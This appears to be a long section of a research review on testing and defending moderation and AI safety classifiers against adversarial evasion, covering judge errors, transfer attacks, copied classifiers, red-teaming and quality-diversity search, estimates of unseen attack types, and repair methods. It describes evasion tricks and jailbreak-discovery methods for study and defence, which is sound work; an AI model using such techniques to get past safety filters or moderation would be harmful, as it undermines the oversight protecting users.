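Judges also make different errors on different systems, which can create false differences between the systems. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), two versions of Llama gave harmful answers to 16.8% and 40.8% of prompts according to a judge based on fixed rules, but 17.2% and 18.4% according to a judge that looked at the content. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), changing only the style of harmful answers increased the share that a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points. Adding more judges doesn't reliably help, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. These judges graded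 chatbot answers rather than comments, so their error rates may not carry over to moderation.

### Rewrites that also fool other moderators

An attacker doesn't always need to practise on the classifier a site uses. *EvoHarmBench* took 1,000 final rewrites targeting each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and tested them unchanged on the other two models. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, which is 66% to 73% of the success rate against the original target.

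Those percentages overstate transfer, because many of the posts would have passed without any rewriting. Rewrites tuned to another model raised each model's miss rate by 14 to 21 percentage points over its rate on the original posts, while rewrites tuned to the model itself raised it by 36 to 41. By this measure, somewhat less than half of the attacker's gain carried over, so a site gets some protection from keeping its choice of classifier secret.

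Attackers can also practise on a copy of the classifier. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study in which researchers trained local models to imitate hate speech detectors. The copies agreed with the detectors on 92% to 95% of texts, and altered texts that fooled a copy often fooled the original as well. Most attacks on the detectors themselves needed more than 100 queries per text, enough for a site to notice and suspend the account, but an attacker with a copy can run most of those queries where the site can't see them.

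### Choosing and cleaning the test texts

Small decisions about which texts to attack can also inflate a result. The earlier study that Becker and colleagues repeated picked 120 hateful texts that all its detectors flagged, but for OpenAI's moderation service it used a lower threshold to pick texts than to count successes. Six of the texts therefore met the test for a successful attack before anyone altered them. When Becker and colleagues drew 120 new texts with matching thresholds, attack success rates fell by an average of six percentage points.

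Machine-made test texts have further problems. Zhu and colleagues used 25 attack methods to make TaeBench, a collection of such texts. The table shows how many texts remained after each automatic filter, and the share that people judged toxic in samples of 200.

| After this step | Texts left | Judged toxic |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 936,742 | 88.5% |
| Removing exact duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% |
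| Checking grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% |
| Removing unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% |
| Removing text that seems harmless | 264,672 | 94.2% |

Nearly half of the texts in the collection were duplicates, so a success rate over the raw texts would count many of them more than once. The last filter kept only texts that two AI models both classed as toxic. If the samples are representative, it removed roughly 33,000 harmless texts but also about 104,000 toxic ones that at least one of the models had failed to recognise. A test of evasion should keep those toxic texts, because automatic cleaning that removes them can make the test easier.

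Zhu and colleagues found that filtering the text used for adversarial training made little difference. They trained one classifier on filtered text and another on the same amount of unfiltered text, then tested both on altered toxic comments and on harmless comments altered to provoke false alarms.

| Added to the training data | DistilBERT: toxic missed | DistilBERT: harmless flagged | Detoxify: toxic missed | Detoxify: harmless flagged |
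|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Unfiltered texts | 16.6% | 76.3% | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Filtered texts | 14.6% | 75.1% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Filtered texts and many altered harmless ones | 16.3% | 53.0% | 22.9% | 4.0% |

Training on altered toxic texts made both classifiers more likely to label altered harmless texts as toxic. Adding altered harmless texts to the training data reversed most of this increase for Detoxify and returned DistilBERT to about where it started, with little change in how many toxic texts either classifier missed. Zhu and colleagues describe the attacks in this test as unseen, but the same 25 methods produced the training and test texts.

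The collection also shows why a test needs to include the miss rate on unaltered texts. The early version of Llama Guard missed 77% of the altered Wikipedia comments, but it had already missed 44% of the toxic comments in the original test set. OpenAI's moderation service missed slightly fewer of the altered comments (22%) than of the original ones (24%). This is probably because the attack programs only alter comments that a practice classifier has caught, which leaves out many that were hard to recognise in the first place.

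### Results on newer systems

Developers have already released successors to the models in *EvoHarmBench*, including GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both as judges of requests to AI applications, along with Jev, a commercial system that answers preset questions with probabilities instead of text. An adaptive search got 11 of 50 harmful requests past GPT-6 Astra and 5 of 50 past Jev, a difference that could be due to chance.

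The tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 used different texts and different attackers, so their rates of 22% and 73% don't show that newer models are harder to evade. Jev's apparent advantage came with more false alarms. It flagged 27% of harmless requests, while the LLM judges flagged between 9% and 17%. The test's harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so all of these systems would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary requests.

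Specialised moderation services seem to have improved only a little. Becker and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about five percentage points less often against OpenAI's newer moderation model than against its predecessor. Even simple letter changes got 67% of their newly drawn texts past the newer model. They checked only about ten altered texts per attack by hand. Between 70% and 100% of these were still as hateful as before, except among the paraphrases, which often changed the target or lost the hate.

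### What a sound test reports

A tester should state how many attempts the attacker had for each text, then report the classifier's miss rate on the unaltered text and the attacker's success rate after one, three, ten and more attempts. These figures show whether the classifier fails early or only after repeated attempts, which matters to a site that suspends users after repeated blocks.

The result also depends on what the attacker sees after each attempt. A site that tells users only that a comment wasn't posted should give the test attacker the same feedback. It can then repeat the test with scores or written reasons to find out the risk of explaining its decisions or of having its classifier copied.

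People should check a random sample of the rewrites that passed the classifier, including ones that an automatic judge rejected. They should first read each rewrite without the original, as users would, and say what they think it means. They need to know any slang and all the languages used in the texts. The tester can then correct the success rate for rewrites that the judge wrongly accepted or rejected.

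Finally, the test needs to include harmless comments, scored at the same threshold and under the same written policy as the attacks. Testers can keep comparisons fair by fixing the false-positive rate first, as *Beyond AUROC* (2026) does for jailbreak detectors at 5% and at 1%. On the imaginary site with 980,000 harmless comments, a 5% limit allows 49,000 false flags and a 1% limit allows 9,800. A classifier that withstands ten attempts at the 5% limit may fail at the 1% limit.

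## Searching for new kinds of attack before users find them

The attacker in *EvoHarmBench* started with posts that had already got past moderation and rewrote them until more of them passed. That measures how far someone can push known evasions, but a defender also needs to learn about kinds of attack that users haven't tried yet. Researchers have looked for them in four main ways:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can't find |
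|---|---|---|---|
| Paying people to break the classifier | A working classifier, paid writers, several rounds of retraining | Labelled texts that fooled the classifier | Tricks that don't occur to the writers or don't fit the task |
| Checklists | Interviews, past research, hand-written test sentences | A separate score for each ability | Weaknesses that nobody put on the list |
| Mining users' posts | Millions of posts, a rule for matching variants to words | Disguised spellings that people really use | Anything people haven't written yet or the rule doesn't match |
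| Automated search | Sample texts, a language model, an automatic judge | Many candidate attacks | Attacks that the model doesn't generate or the judge doesn't recognise |

### Paying people to break the classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a BERT classifier on Wikipedia comments and asked crowdworkers to write messages that it would pass but that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger. The workers could earn up to five points, with two tries for each point, and saw the classifier's output after every try. Once the researchers had 1,000 successful messages, they retrained the classifier on them and started another round. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

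The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Their methods also changed. When the researchers simply asked for offensive messages, 18% contained a common swear word. Among the messages that fooled the classifier, 3% did in the first round and 1% in the third, while the share containing "not" rose from 6% to 10%. The successful messages also relied more on figurative language and knowledge of the world.

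The researchers then showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply. The average score went back up to 2.89, although the classifier had been retrained three times. In one conversation, someone mentions that they love to read, and the other person answers "reading the menu doesnt count". The first three rounds could not have revealed this weakness, because the workers had no conversation to reply to.

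Retraining also led to more false alarms. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the classifier's recall rose from 82% to 86%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85% to 71%.

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger project on hate speech. Over four months, 20 trained annotators wrote 41,255 hateful and harmless entries in four rounds, taking ideas from real hateful posts in the last two. The current classifier got 54.7% of entries wrong in the first round, then 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three.

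These figures are hard to interpret. From the second round on, half of the entries were earlier ones with small edits that reversed the correct label. Annotators made these edits without seeing the classifier's verdicts, which may explain part of the fall. But the annotators also became more skilled, so the classifier may have improved more than the figures show.

Paid writers also have habits, and some of the annotators reused one sentence pattern, changing only the group it named, until the researchers banned such templates. The classifier did well on entries by people whose writing it had trained on, but substantially worse on entries by others. Training on the first round, which annotators had written from imagination, lowered the classifier's F1 on the third round's more realistic entries from 0.66 to 0.63. As with Redwood's contractors, what the classifier learned depended on who wrote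 the attacks and what instructions they had.

### Checklists of language functions

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from software engineering, where testers check each function of a program separately. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, asking, for example, what moderation systems get wrong. This gave them 59 candidate functions, and they kept 29. Eighteen cover forms of hate, such as threats and hate phrased as a question, and 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hate. The test has 3,728 short sentences, most of them made by inserting the names of different groups into templates.

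Testing a classifier separately on each kind of sentence can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. In December 2020, Perspective's score for identity attacks correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences and 95% of harmless complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". But it correctly classified only 16% of sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, and only 4% of sentences that negated a hateful statement. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that three open language models still misclassified between 77% and 94% of the condemning quotations.

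A good score is less informative. Röttger and colleagues caution that passing a test shows only the absence of one particular weakness. The last classifier that Vidgen's annotators attacked scored 95% on HateCheck, yet it got 27.7% of their new entries wrong. The 95% was also not fully independent evidence, because the annotators' second-round instructions drew on many of the same known weaknesses as HateCheck.

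The choice of functions also leaves gaps. Röttger and colleagues kept only functions they could test with a single English text and a clear correct label. They therefore left out humour, on which people disagree, and anything that depends on earlier comments. The list is fixed, so it becomes outdated as language changes.

Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the method to ten languages and 36,582 sentences in *Multilingual HateCheck*. Native speakers adapted the sentences, and the researchers added tests that would make no sense in English, such as Arabic written in the Latin-based chat alphabet. A classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese caught 61% of the hateful sentences in this alphabet, compared with 83% to 86% for three other Arabic spelling changes. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) uses the method to test large language models on low-resource languages of Southeast Asia.

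Test sentences can be much easier to catch than the disguised text people actually post. The same classifier caught 89% of the Mandarin test sentences with sound-alike characters, while more capable models missed about half of the disguised insults that people had posted on RedNote. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and texts differ, but a high score on a checklist doesn't mean that a site has dealt with that kind of evasion.

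### Mining what users already write

Instead of inventing disguises, defenders can collect them. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, describe ANTHRO, a program that searched more than 18 million sentences from sources such as Reddit, Wikipedia discussions and news comments. It looks for words that sound alike, have the same meaning and differ in spelling:

1. ANTHRO gives each word a code for its sound. It uses an extended version of Soundex, an old system for matching surnames, in which "Smith" and "Smyth" share the code S530. The extended version also treats a symbol that looks like a letter as that letter.
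2. It groups the words that have the same code.
3. To find variants of a word, it takes the word's group and keeps only spellings that are a few letter changes away. "Dirrrty", for example, is two added letters away from "dirty".

This produced more than 600,000 variants, including words with repeated letters, hyphens and capitals in odd places.

The researchers also tested how realistic the usual attack programs are. They used TextBugger, a program that imitates typing errors, to generate about 152,000 variants of some 3,000 offensive words, and found only 7% of the variants in a set of 34 million news comments. For two programs that substitute accented or look-alike letters, the share was below 0.3%. For ANTHRO it was 56%, although its sources also included news comments, which gave it an advantage. A site that trains its classifier only on a program's typos may therefore spend much of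 its effort on spellings that hardly anyone uses.

The researchers mined a second set of real variants from a separate collection of comments and retrained BERT on it. This lowered ANTHRO's attack success rate from 71–82%, depending on the test collection, to 30–41%.

But ANTHRO finds only words that sound like a word it already has, and only in English. It would never connect "the kettle" with an unpopular classmate or find a polite paraphrase of an insult. It also can't find a disguise before someone has used it, but mining can give a site advance notice if the disguise is already used elsewhere, much as changes on Flashback preceded changes on Familjeliv.

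### Withholding a type of harm from a program

Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, gave the first formal statement of the task of finding new attacks automatically. A program receives a toxic comment, *x*, and produces a new one, *u*. The attempt succeeds if it meets three conditions:

- *u* is still toxic.
- The classifier labels *u* as harmless.
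- *u* belongs to all the types of harm that *x* belongs to, and to at least one more.

To test this, the researchers used news-site comments that people had labelled for five types of harm: identity attacks, insults, obscenity, sexually explicit text and threats. They withheld one type at a time, drew 25 toxic comments from outside that type, and had several programs rewrite them. A rewrite counted as a success if Perspective passed it and PaLM 2, a Google language model, classified it as the withheld type.

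The table shows success rates for three of the programs. The first replaces words with synonyms. Polyjuice uses the small language model GPT-2 to edit sentences, for instance by negating or rearranging them. Discover-Adapt uses PaLM 2 to list kinds of toxicity and then rewrite the comment to fit one of them.

| Withheld type | Synonyms | Polyjuice | Discover-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 0% | 2.8% | 5.0% |
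| Sexually explicit | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Insult | 0% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Obscenity | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Threat | 0% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

Even the best program for each type succeeded only 2.0% to 5.4% of the time. Polyjuice got 35% to 49% of its texts past Perspective, but only 5% to 14% belonged to the withheld type. More of Discover-Adapt's texts belonged to the withheld type (14% to 26%), but fewer got past Perspective.

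The exact percentages are not very reliable. They are averages over repeated samples of 50 texts, so 5% corresponds to two or three texts. PaLM 2's labels matched people's labels for about 76% to 86% of comments, so some of those two or three texts may be mislabelled. When obscenity was the withheld type, PaLM 2 also labelled 34% of the synonym program's texts as obscene. Swapping in synonyms seldom adds a new kind of harm, so either some of PaLM 2's labels were wrong or the original labels had missed some obscenity.

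The withheld types were also "unseen" only in the sense that the sample comments did not include them. Perspective's developers knew about all five, and PaLM 2's training data surely included threats and insults. The researchers needed known labels to score the results, so their experiment tests whether a program can turn one familiar type of harm into another, which is easier than finding a type that nobody has named.

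A new type of harm is also different from a new way of disguising harm. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a study of a commercial filter for AI systems, describes failures of both kinds. The filter missed requests disguised as role-play or rewritten in classical Chinese, and it missed requests about gambling, a category its developers had not covered. Lal and colleagues reward only new types of harm, so a program could score well by turning insults into subtly worded threats, without using a new disguise. It would score nothing for writing the same insults vertically, even if it had invented that disguise.

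### Search methods that reward variety

A search that rewards only success tends to find one trick and repeat it. Quality-diversity search instead collects good solutions of many kinds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, as the first to use this approach for attacks on language models. In a typical version, the program keeps a grid with a row for each topic and a column for each style of attack. It compares a new attack only with the one already in its cell and keeps the stronger, so it can keep a weak attack of a rare kind even after finding stronger attacks of more common kinds.

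*Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version without a fixed grid. The program sorts attacks into families by their meaning and tries to maximise

*total = best score in family 1 + best score in family 2 + … + best score in family k*

while keeping the families sufficiently different. Suppose the program has ten misspellings in one family, and the best scores 0.9. An eleventh misspelling that scores 0.88 adds nothing to the total, but a paraphrase in a new family adds 0.5 even if that is all it scores.

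Rewarding variety seems to produce more varied attacks. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), every version of the method covered more kinds of attack than two earlier methods, and the one that rewarded only success did worst. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) found that a search divided into families covered more topics than an ordinary search and reached a higher maximum toxicity score (0.73, compared with 0.47). However, the researchers ran each search only a few times, and both searches found similar numbers of moderately toxic results.

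These programs look for prompts that make a language model write something toxic, so a high Perspective score counts as success. A search for evasions would aim for low scores instead, so it would need a second judge to check that the text is still harmful. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) found that automated attacks have become broader and easier to repeat, but that automated judging is still unreliable.

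A program could also cover many topics with only one disguise, such as by insulting people's cooking, gardens and driving with the same misspelling. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) comes closer to what a defender needs, because it labels each cell with the attack's strategy and encoding. Defenders can then group the attacks and decide which to deal with first.

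Someone still has to choose the labels. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who test language models, found that some defined diversity within categories they had set beforehand (22 categories in one case) and overlooked risks outside them.

### Listing the stages of reading

Evasion works because a classifier processes text differently from how a person reads it. Defenders can choose better categories by going through the stages of reading and asking where a classifier and a person could diverge on their own site.

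| Stage | What a person does | What the classifier may do instead | Question for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Recognises shapes | Receive codes | Which different codes look the same in our fonts? |
| Tokens | Recognises a word despite errors | Receive unfamiliar fragments | Which readable spellings does our tokeniser break up? |
| Language | Follows several languages, scripts and sounds | Handle some much better than others | What do our users write that our training data lacks? |
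| Inference | Works out what a sentence implies | Rely on the usual associations of its words | Which kinds of abuse need no abusive word? |
| Shared knowledge | Remembers the conversation, the news and the group's slang | Receive one comment alone | What do our readers know that the classifier isn't given? |
| Layout | Notices position, colour and spacing | Receive a plain sequence of text | What do we display but remove before scoring? |

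Asking the last question would have pointed defenders towards layout attacks before anyone invented the one that Yang and colleagues published in 2026. The table also shows gaps in existing tests. HateCheck has five tests of altered spelling and several that require inference, but none for look-alike letters from other alphabets, mixed languages, new coded words or layout.

Defenders can also look for attacks that combine two stages. Six stages make 15 pairs, and a repair that works for one stage may fail when the attack also involves another. For example, a program that converts romanised Tamil back into Tamil script probably won't recognise a romanised word written vertically.

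Going through the table takes little enough effort to repeat whenever the site changes. Before a forum introduces coloured text, for example, its developers can ask the layout question. Developers of a site that publishes only plain text can spend less time on layout and more on the languages their users write in.

This exercise suggests where attacks might occur but not what form they will take. Under "shared knowledge", for example, a defender can predict that users will invent coded words, but not which words. The six stages also come from attacks researchers already know about, so a new kind of evasion might not fit any of them.

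### Estimating how much remains unseen

None of these searches shows how many kinds of attack are still missing. A statistical method from wartime code-breaking offers an estimate. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 after working on the problem with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. It uses the types that have appeared exactly once:

*chance that the next example is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ examples seen*

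Suppose a site has logged 200 successful evasions and sorted them by type, and 14 of them belong to types that occur only once in the log. The chance that the next evasion is of a new type is about 14 ÷ 200, or 7%. If one evasion is removed from the log at random, there is a 14 in 200 chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 199, and the next evasion is about as likely to be of a type not yet in the log. At 7% per evasion, the chance of at least one new type among the next ten is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

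*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied such estimates to software testing, treating each kind of program behaviour like a species to be discovered. A related formula from ecology estimates the number of types still missing as roughly *f₁*² ÷ (2*f₂*), where *f₁* is the number of types that have appeared once and *f₂* the number that have appeared twice. If seven types on the site had appeared twice, the estimate would be 14² ÷ (2 × 7), or 14 missing types. Most of them would probably be rare, since together they account for only about 7% of evasions.

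The 7% estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 200 examples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an upper limit on the error, which is about 36 percentage points for 200 examples at 95% confidence, so the true chance could be anywhere from 0% to 43%. The limit covers the worst case, and the actual error is usually much smaller, but a site would need more than 10,000 logged evasions to lower that limit to 5 points.

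The estimate also depends on how finely the site divides its types. If it counts a dot inside a word and a hyphen inside a word as different types, more types will occur only once and the estimate will rise. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities into 78 narrower types, a larger share of the data fell into types with too few examples. A site therefore has to use the same definitions each month if it wants to compare estimates. It should probably separate two disguises only if they need different repairs.

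The estimate also assumes that evasions arrive independently and that each type's share stays the same. This stops being true when attackers react to the site's defences. Suppose 120 of the 200 logged evasions used look-alike letters and the site then blocks that trick. Even if everyone who used it gives up, the chance that the next evasion is new rises to 14 ÷ 80, or 17.5%, because the other 80 evasions include all 14 types seen once. If some of them look for another trick instead, the chance could be higher, and defenders can't tell from the old log by how much.

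One of Böhme's forecasts was too low for a similar reason. After ten minutes, a testing program had run 70.5% of the statements in a piece of software, and the forecast for fifteen minutes was 71.7%, but the program reached 83.3%. It creates new tests by modifying earlier ones that reached new code, so one discovery can quickly lead to many more. Attackers can likewise build on a trick that has worked.

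The other weakness is that the log contains only evasions that somebody noticed. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. Readers may report misspelt insults every day but never recognise a dog whistle. If every type in the log had occurred at least twice, the formula would give a 0% chance of a new type, even if the site was publishing many unrecognised dog whistles.

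## Noticing and correcting for a new attack after it appears

A site should expect to publish some abuse because it can't yet detect every evasion. The harm depends partly on how long each evasion keeps working. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Position* that developers should plan to recover quickly from attacks as well as resist them. In a benchmark they cite, the best defence withstood the worst attack only 3.3% of the time.

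### Resilience and its two delays

Dai and colleagues call this goal adversarial resilience. It limits a classifier's error before, during and after the arrival of a new attack:

- On attacks it has already seen, the error stays at or below *δ<sub>k</sub>*.
- When a new attack appears, the error may rise, but only to a looser limit, *δ<sub>u</sub>*.
- Within a set time, *Δt*, of the attack's first use, an updated classifier brings the error back to *δ<sub>k</sub>* or below, with the new attack included.
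- On unaltered comments, the error never exceeds *δ<sub>c</sub>*.

Most tests of robustness examine a classifier at a single moment, so they can't check the recovery time.

This definition counts time from when attackers first use the trick. Dai and colleagues also describe an easier version of the problem, which counts from when the defender learns how the attack works, for example from a research paper or its own security team. A site that measures only the easier version can seem to respond quickly even if a trick worked for months before anyone noticed. It should therefore record the time from first use to detection separately from the time from detection to repair. Once moderators know a trick, they can search old posts for its earliest appearance.

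Suppose people post 200 comments a day that use a new trick, and the classifier misses 180 of them. If the site takes 20 days to notice the trick and 3 more to repair the classifier, it publishes 4,140 of these comments. Halving the repair time would prevent 270 of them, and halving the detection time would prevent 1,800. If use of the trick doubles every week, the last week before the repair accounts for about half of the total, so a day saved late in the process matters more than it would at a constant rate.

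### Signals that something has changed

A site can watch for several signs of a new attack, all of which also have harmless causes.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Harmless causes |
|---|---|---|
| Readers report a post | Abuse that readers understand | Dislike of the writer or the opinion |
| Two classifiers disagree | A disguise that fools only one of them | Borderline posts, a vague policy |
| Two versions of a post get different decisions | Look-alike letters, mixed languages, unusual layout | Translation errors, foreign names |
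| A post has unfamiliar characters or tokens | Misspellings, invisible characters | New products, emoji, a new group of users |
| Many posts resemble each other | Copied abuse, a new coded word | News, jokes, song lyrics |

The two versions might be a comment before and after character clean-up, or a comment and its translation, as in the Tamil–English study.

Disagreement between models is a noisy signal of a new attack. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had several models apply the rules of the social network Bluesky to real posts. Sometimes Gemma 4 labeled a post rude and Qwen 3.5 labeled it safe. When two of the researchers judged such cases independently, they agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time. Many disagreements may therefore come from unclear rules rather than an attack.

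Searching for posts that resemble known violations finds more missed violations than reading random posts. Majumdar and colleagues took 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations and found the 1,000 unlabelled posts closest to them in meaning. They judged that 34.6% of these neighbours broke the rules, compared with 2.7% of randomly chosen posts. At those rates, a moderator would find about thirteen times as many missed violations per post read. The posts included images, and many of the labels concerned sexual content, so the ratio could differ for insults. The method also finds only posts that resemble something the site has already caught.

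A site can detect gradual change, called drift, by comparing this week's posts with earlier ones. Suppose a word normally appears 40 times a day and appears 75 times today. If its appearances are independent, the daily count typically varies by about the square root of 40, or 6.3. Today's count is 35 above average, which is 5.5 times the typical variation. A site that tracks 50,000 words and investigates each one whose count is more than three times the typical variation above average would get roughly 70 false alarms a day by chance. In practice there would be more, because word use also rises and falls with the news.

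*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safeguard for chatbots that detects unfamiliar prompts and keeps learning from them. After its last update, the safeguard still had a median F1 of 0.85 on familiar prompts. It needed more updates to learn some attacks than others, including prompts translated into Zulu. In a comment section, the same kind of detector would probably flag harmless comments in Zulu because its training data contained few of them.

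### Evasions that raise no alarm

If pupils use "kettle" as a mocking nickname for a classmate, the message "The kettle is boiling again" still has ordinary letters, common words and a normal layout. Two classifiers will probably agree that it is harmless, and so will a classifier that reads a translation. If only a few pupils use the nickname, "kettle" won't appear often enough to stand out. The pupils who understand the joke are unlikely to report it, and the victim may not know about it.

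*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* raises the same objection to AdaptiveGuard, that harmful text that looks like ordinary traffic may never trigger an update. It also points out that stored examples of past attacks can't help with one nobody has encountered. The system it describes looks for failures in real traffic and asks people to confirm only a few of them.

A site can find some quiet evasions by having moderators read a random sample of its published comments, but finding rare ones takes a lot of reading. If one comment in 10,000 uses a trick, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing an example. For a 95% chance, moderators would have to read about 30,000 comments, which would take 250 hours at half a minute each. They could also read an example and fail to recognise it.

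The best source is often someone who knows the hidden meaning. If a report form includes the question "What does this mean, and whom is it about?", a pupil can tell a moderator in one sentence what the kettle means. Without an explanation, even fifty reports might not help the moderator understand it.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

When an alarm goes off, a person should usually decide whether the posts break the rules before the site changes its classifier. The classifier can't label these posts reliably, because a new attack may have fooled it. Dai and colleagues suggest using a detector to pick out possible new attacks and having people label a few of them, though they add that attackers may learn to fool the detector too.

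Even a modest alarm rate creates a lot of work. If the imaginary site with 1,000,000 comments sends 0.5% of them to review, moderators must read 5,000 comments, which takes about 42 hours. Software can reduce this work by grouping similar comments. If the 5,000 fall into 200 groups and moderators read five comments from each, they finish in a little over eight hours. But they may miss a harmful comment that the software put in a group of harmless ones.

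Grouping also reduces moderators' exposure to abuse, since they don't have to read the same threat hundreds of times. A queue of suspected attacks contains far more abuse than an ordinary comment section, so better detection makes the job more unpleasant. A site can limit each person's hours on this queue and rotate the work.

Long moderation policies also add to moderators' workload. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. Moderators applying such long policies will sometimes disagree, and each mistake can become a wrong label in the training data. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for disagreement while 20 expert moderators labelled 50,000 RedNote posts. In each of five rounds, a random tenth of the labels went through a second, blind review, and the moderators had to redo the work unless agreement exceeded 95%.

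### Choosing a repair

Before changing a classifier, developers need to find out whether it caused the failure. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, offered people money to get past a chatbot's safeguards. One entry looked like a complete success, but the classifier had detected the harmful answer, and a software error had then let through up to 128 more tokens. Similarly, a comment site's classifier may score the cleaned-up text correctly while another program publishes the comment anyway.

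If the classifier did fail, a narrow rule is usually the fastest repair. Developers can add a new look-alike letter to the clean-up table or send every post with a certain phrase to review. A site with an LLM moderator can instead edit the written policy. Retraining takes longer and needs labelled examples, but the classifier may then recognise variations that a rule would miss. Developers can use a rule until the retrained classifier is ready.

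Lu and colleagues tested another repair, which is to edit a library of past decisions. Their system, CaseLaw, searches 40,000 labelled posts for the 16 cases most similar to a new post. It discards any that are not similar enough and applies the most common label among the rest. If none remain, the post goes to a person. Moderators can change the outcome for a whole type of post by relabelling or adding cases.

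The test concerned posts that set men and women against each other. A policy revision changed the correct labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The table shows averages over four levels of risk.

| System | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |

CaseLaw received the revised labels for its library, but the fine-tuned model apparently was not retrained on them. The comparison therefore shows that a site can adopt a new policy by having moderators relabel cases, but not that relabelling works better than retraining.

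A new disguise also differs from a new policy because moderators have to notice a disguised insult before they can add it to the library. If the insult resembles a harmless case there, that case will count toward publishing it, and no person will review it.

### Learning nine alterations in sequence

Retraining a classifier on the newest trick can make it worse at detecting older ones. *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured this with the nine ways of altering Jigsaw comments that ContiGuard later reused. A BERT classifier was trained on one type after another, then tested on all nine. The table compares its accuracy on five of them after the whole sequence with that of classifiers trained on only one type. Half of the comments were harmless, so guessing would score 50%.

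| Alteration (place in the sequence) | Trained on this type only | Trained in sequence | DynDetect, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted characters (1st) | 81.2% | 54.3% | 82.5% |
| Repeated letters (2nd) | 83.9% | 58.6% | 75.2% |
| Look-alike characters (5th) | 81.0% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Abbreviations (7th) | 80.5% | 54.1% | 80.3% |
| Distracting words (9th) | 90.8% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
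| Average of all nine | 85.0% | 65.6% | 83.3% |

With ordinary training, the classifier did well on the last two types but scored between 54% and 67% on the seven earlier ones, because it had lost most of what it had learned about them.

DynDetect, the researchers' own method, keeps a few examples of earlier alterations. While DynDetect learns a new type, it compares the features, or internal numbers, that the old and new versions of the classifier give to the stored examples:

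*training loss = classification loss + feature loss*

The feature loss is small when the two sets of features are similar, so training favours changes that preserve how the classifier represents old attacks. Without this loss, average accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8%. The order of the alterations mattered little, and average accuracy stayed between 82% and 83% in three other orders.

Training on new attacks still made DynDetect worse at detecting some earlier ones. It was nearly nine points less accurate on repeated letters than a classifier trained only on that type of attack. From the third stage through the seventh, it detected one insult with swapped letters, but it missed the same insult after training on the eighth type of attack, which adds an introduction by a supposed expert.

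A classifier trained on all nine types together did slightly better, at 86.4%. A site that can keep its old training data and retrain on everything therefore has little reason to train in sequence. Continual learning is more useful when full retraining takes too long or when the old comments are no longer available, perhaps because privacy rules required the site to delete them.

Updating a classifier in practice would be harder than in this test. Kang, Xu and colleagues gave the classifier thousands of labelled training comments for each alteration, whereas a site may have only a few examples of a new trick. The final tests contained only altered comments, so they don't show whether the updates made the classifier worse at judging ordinary ones. Avoiding that harm is one of Dai and colleagues' conditions. Attackers can also combine tricks. The score of a classifier trained on inserted characters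 fell from 81% to between 72% and 75% when the comments also had a second alteration.

### Turning one example into a thousand

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how much a defender can learn from very few examples. They worked on jailbreaks, not toxic comments, and their models are now old, but a site could use the same procedure:

1. Someone finds a successful attack.
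2. A language model describes the strategy and writes 1,000 similar attacks with different content. The researchers call this proliferation.
3. Developers update the safeguard with the found attack, the new ones and a set of harmless requests.
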